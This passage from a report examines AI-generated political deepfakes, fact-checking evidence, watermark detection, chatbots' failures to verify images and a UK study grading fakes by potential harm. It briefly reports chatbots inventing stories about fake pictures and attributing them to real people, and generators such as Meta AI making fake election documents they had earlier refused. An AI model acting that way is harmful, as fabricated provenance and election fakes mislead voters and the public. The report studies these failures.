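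Some evidence also suggests that political actors limit how they use AI. Daepp and colleagues interviewed people in Taiwan and India, then sorted the uses of AI they heard about by whether the AI was obvious or hidden and whether the picture praised or attacked its subject. Many pictures praised candidates, and Indian creators often made the use of AI obvious or kept to flattering material because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Anonymous accounts face much less of either risk, so this restraint probably doesn't extend to places like 4chan, where AI-generated images are often hateful.

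To find out whether hateful images change attitudes, researchers would have to measure attitudes before and after people see them. The experiments described earlier took a similar approach with fake speeches by Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, and found that the damage to the politicians' reputations mostly faded within a week. Seeing contempt for a minority in a feed every day for years could have a cumulative effect that a single video can't. To test whether abuse drives people out of debate, researchers would need to track whether its targets post less, avoid interviews or decide not to run for office.

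### The work of checking

A fake takes seconds to make and can take a fact-checker hours to disprove. The UK study lists the evidence that Full Fact used in 112 articles about content that was, or might have been, AI-generated:

| Evidence | Articles |
|---|---|
| Visual or audio glitches | 68 |
| Details that conflicted with verified facts | 63 |
| No credible report of the supposed event | 60 |
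| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 |
| Watermarks | 36 |
| Testimony from the person or organization involved | 32 |
| Outside experts | 19 |
| The account's track record | 18 |
| The account's own admission that it used AI | 11 |

The articles used an average of just over three kinds of evidence each, but Full Fact stated with certainty in only 33 of the 112 cases that AI was involved. In another 13, it called AI involvement almost certain or used similar wording. Audio was especially difficult to judge because a skilled human impersonator can sound like a generated voice.

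Watermarks provided the strongest evidence that pictures were AI-generated. Half of the 36 watermarks came from Google's Gemini, and 13 of those were invisible SynthID marks, which Google's tools embed in the picture. But Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) notes that Gemini recognizes only content from Google's own tools, although OpenAI now uses SynthID too. A fact-checker has to check a suspected ChatGPT picture on a separate OpenAI website. If a check finds no mark, the picture may still have come from another AI tool.

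A California law that took effect on August 2, 2026, requires large AI companies to put invisible labels on their output and offer the public a free detection tool. That month, Indicator tested what thirteen companies offered and concluded in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* that the tools "need work".

None of this evidence measures how many hours fact-checkers spend on AI-generated content. It makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, but an AI-generated picture with a visible watermark may take less time to check than a misleading statistic. The harm to public debate also depends on what fact-checkers would otherwise have done. The public loses much more if they drop a check on a minister's false claim about hospital waiting times to debunk a fake that few people believed than if they swap one viral hoax for another.

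### Asking a chatbot

People increasingly ask chatbots whether a picture is real, which could reduce fact-checkers' workload. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how well this works for US elections. In the first part of the test, its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and presented six chatbots with false claims. All six rejected every theory, even under repeated questioning, but half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

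The chatbots did much worse with pictures. The researchers had AI tools produce fake evidence of election fraud, including a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. They then asked the chatbots whether the images were authentic. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of the chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made. Norden told Hendrix that they were "uniformly bad" at this, and that some made up stories about the pictures and credited them to real people as photographs.

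Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that the researchers repeated the test after the California law took effect. Gemini did better because it read the hidden labels, and it also took more care to tell users that a missing label didn't prove a picture was real. Most of the other chatbots didn't check for labels at all.

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the researchers reran their requests for fake images on six generators in October, only one company showed real safety improvements. That company was evidently OpenAI, since ChatGPT now responded with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

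Chatbots also missed fakes in other tests. NewsGuard showed three chatbots 20 videos from OpenAI's Sora with the watermarks removed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports failure rates of 95% for Grok, 92.5% for ChatGPT and 78% for Gemini. NewsGuard found that the chatbots usually noticed the watermarks when they were visible. In the Philippines, a chatbot failed to identify a fake photograph of a lawmaker that it had generated itself, according to Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025).

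The problem also affects real photos. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that seven chatbots often got basic facts wrong when tested on ten pictures by photojournalists.

In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put a neutral question about each claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT before publishing their article on it. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and 6 afterwards. In at least 14 of the 33, a chatbot accepted an AI-generated, edited or otherwise fake picture or video as real. Only in the case of the Emirates fire did a chatbot treat something real as fake. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

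Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI objected that some questions linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures. These are fair points about how often ordinary users get a wrong answer, but they apply less easily to the Brennan Center's tests, in which the researchers gave the chatbots the fakes directly.

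Chatbots also depend on the fact-checkers they might replace. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article. Chatbots are therefore least useful in the first hours after a fake appears, before a fact-checker has written about it.

### Grading harm in the UK

The 112 articles come from a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, the most systematic attempt to sort AI-generated fakes by the harm they might do. Full Fact published the articles between January 1, 2025 and March 31, 2026, and the researchers found most of them by searching its website for terms such as "AI" and "artificial". Of the 112 items, 66 were videos and 46 were images, and 71 concerned politics. A common type imitated Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing invented fines, taxes or limits on personal freedom.

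Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues graded each item with a series of questions:

- Would someone who believed it have a substantially false idea of what happened?
- If so, could acting on that idea have real consequences?
- Did enough people believe it to bring those consequences about?
- Could those people act on it, and did they have a motive to?

An item had "substantive potential" for harm only if it passed every step and earlier research had linked similar claims to similar effects. Brief anger or fear didn't count as harm, and neither did a false belief in itself.

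| Result | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | An AI-generated picture of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when he really was in custody |
| No real consequences | 19 | A supercar that survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few believers | 24 | A cruise ship dumping human waste at sea |
| Believers unable or unwilling to act | 6 | The Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire |
| Substantive potential for harm | 46 | Masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital |

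The study also reports 18 narrowly inaccurate items, leaving 94 that were substantially false or misleading, but the full breakdown adds up to 112 only if the count is 17. With either count, 66 items (58.9%) had little or no potential for specific harm and 46 (41.1%) had substantive potential.

Those 46 items had 78 potential consequences in eight areas: unrest and vigilante violence, serious abuse, financial scams, health, trust in the police and courts, climate policy, belief in conspiracy theories, and wider political and social attitudes. The researchers linked 11 items to conspiracy theories and three to trust in the police, but described only one item each for scams, health and climate policy. Half of the 78 consequences would have affected all or a large part of society.

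Full Fact chooses claims partly because they could hurt people, so the 41% probably overstates the share of AI-generated images that could cause harm. The grades also describe potential harm, and the researchers say that proving an actual effect would take further work. In a separate trial of the grading method, doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison warned that such complex judgments could be inconsistent. The UK team responded by having its grades reviewed, but the graders worked for the organization whose articles they were grading.

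The study is less convincing on general distrust. It concludes that all 94 substantially false items gave the public more reason to distrust information. But that conclusion follows from how the model defines a false claim, and the researchers didn't measure anyone's trust.

The study's most useful contribution may be separating the harmless items from the rest. The Maduro picture and the Birmingham picture would carry equal weight in a count of fakes, although the Maduro picture gave people a roughly correct idea of a real event. The Birmingham picture showed an attack by a "migrant mob" that never happened, and it got more than 1.7 million views after Elon Musk shared it.

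### Why view counts can't show harm

In the UK study, 22 items had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for harm. The cruise ship video had more than 1.8 million views, but most people who replied to it recognized it as fake. A deepfake of the MP George Freeman defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, but it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. An AI-generated video about a coup in France reportedly prompted an African leader to contact President Emmanuel Macron.

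A view count also can't show what people would have thought without seeing the image. Suppose 40% of those who saw a hateful image of migrants are hostile to migrants, compared with 20% of those who didn't see it. The image may have doubled hostility, or it may have had no effect if people who were already hostile were more likely to follow the accounts that post such images. The view count would be the same in both cases. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI in the 2024 elections, adds that people's economic circumstances, culture and personal experience influence their votes more than AI-generated content does.

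A field experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that hides AI-generated political images for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. After two months, they could compare the groups' trust in news, attitudes toward migrants and willingness to post about politics. The effects would probably be small, so the experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. The extension would also have to detect AI-generated political images reliably, which is difficult.

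Even a perfect experiment of this kind could miss general distrust. People whose feeds contain no AI-generated images still hear about deepfakes from friends and the news, so they might lose as much trust as people who see the images. To detect that loss, researchers would have to compare whole places or periods.

Foos and Bischof made such a comparison for a newspaper, in a 2021 study cited by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues. After the Hillsborough football disaster of 1989, people in Merseyside boycotted The Sun, a tabloid hostile to the European Union. Foos and Bischof followed public opinion over three decades and found that attitudes toward the EU became more positive in Merseyside relative to other areas. The boycott had nothing to do with Europe, so it is unlikely that people gave up the paper because they already held pro-European views.

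AI-generated images rarely offer such a clean break. A platform could create one by introducing a filter or clear labels in randomly chosen regions several months before the rest, and letting outside researchers survey people in both groups. To study the effects of abuse, researchers could follow several hundred local politicians over a few years, recording every hostile AI-generated image of them, how often they post and whether they run again. They would need to record ordinary insults and threats too, or they might blame AI for resignations that would have happened without it.
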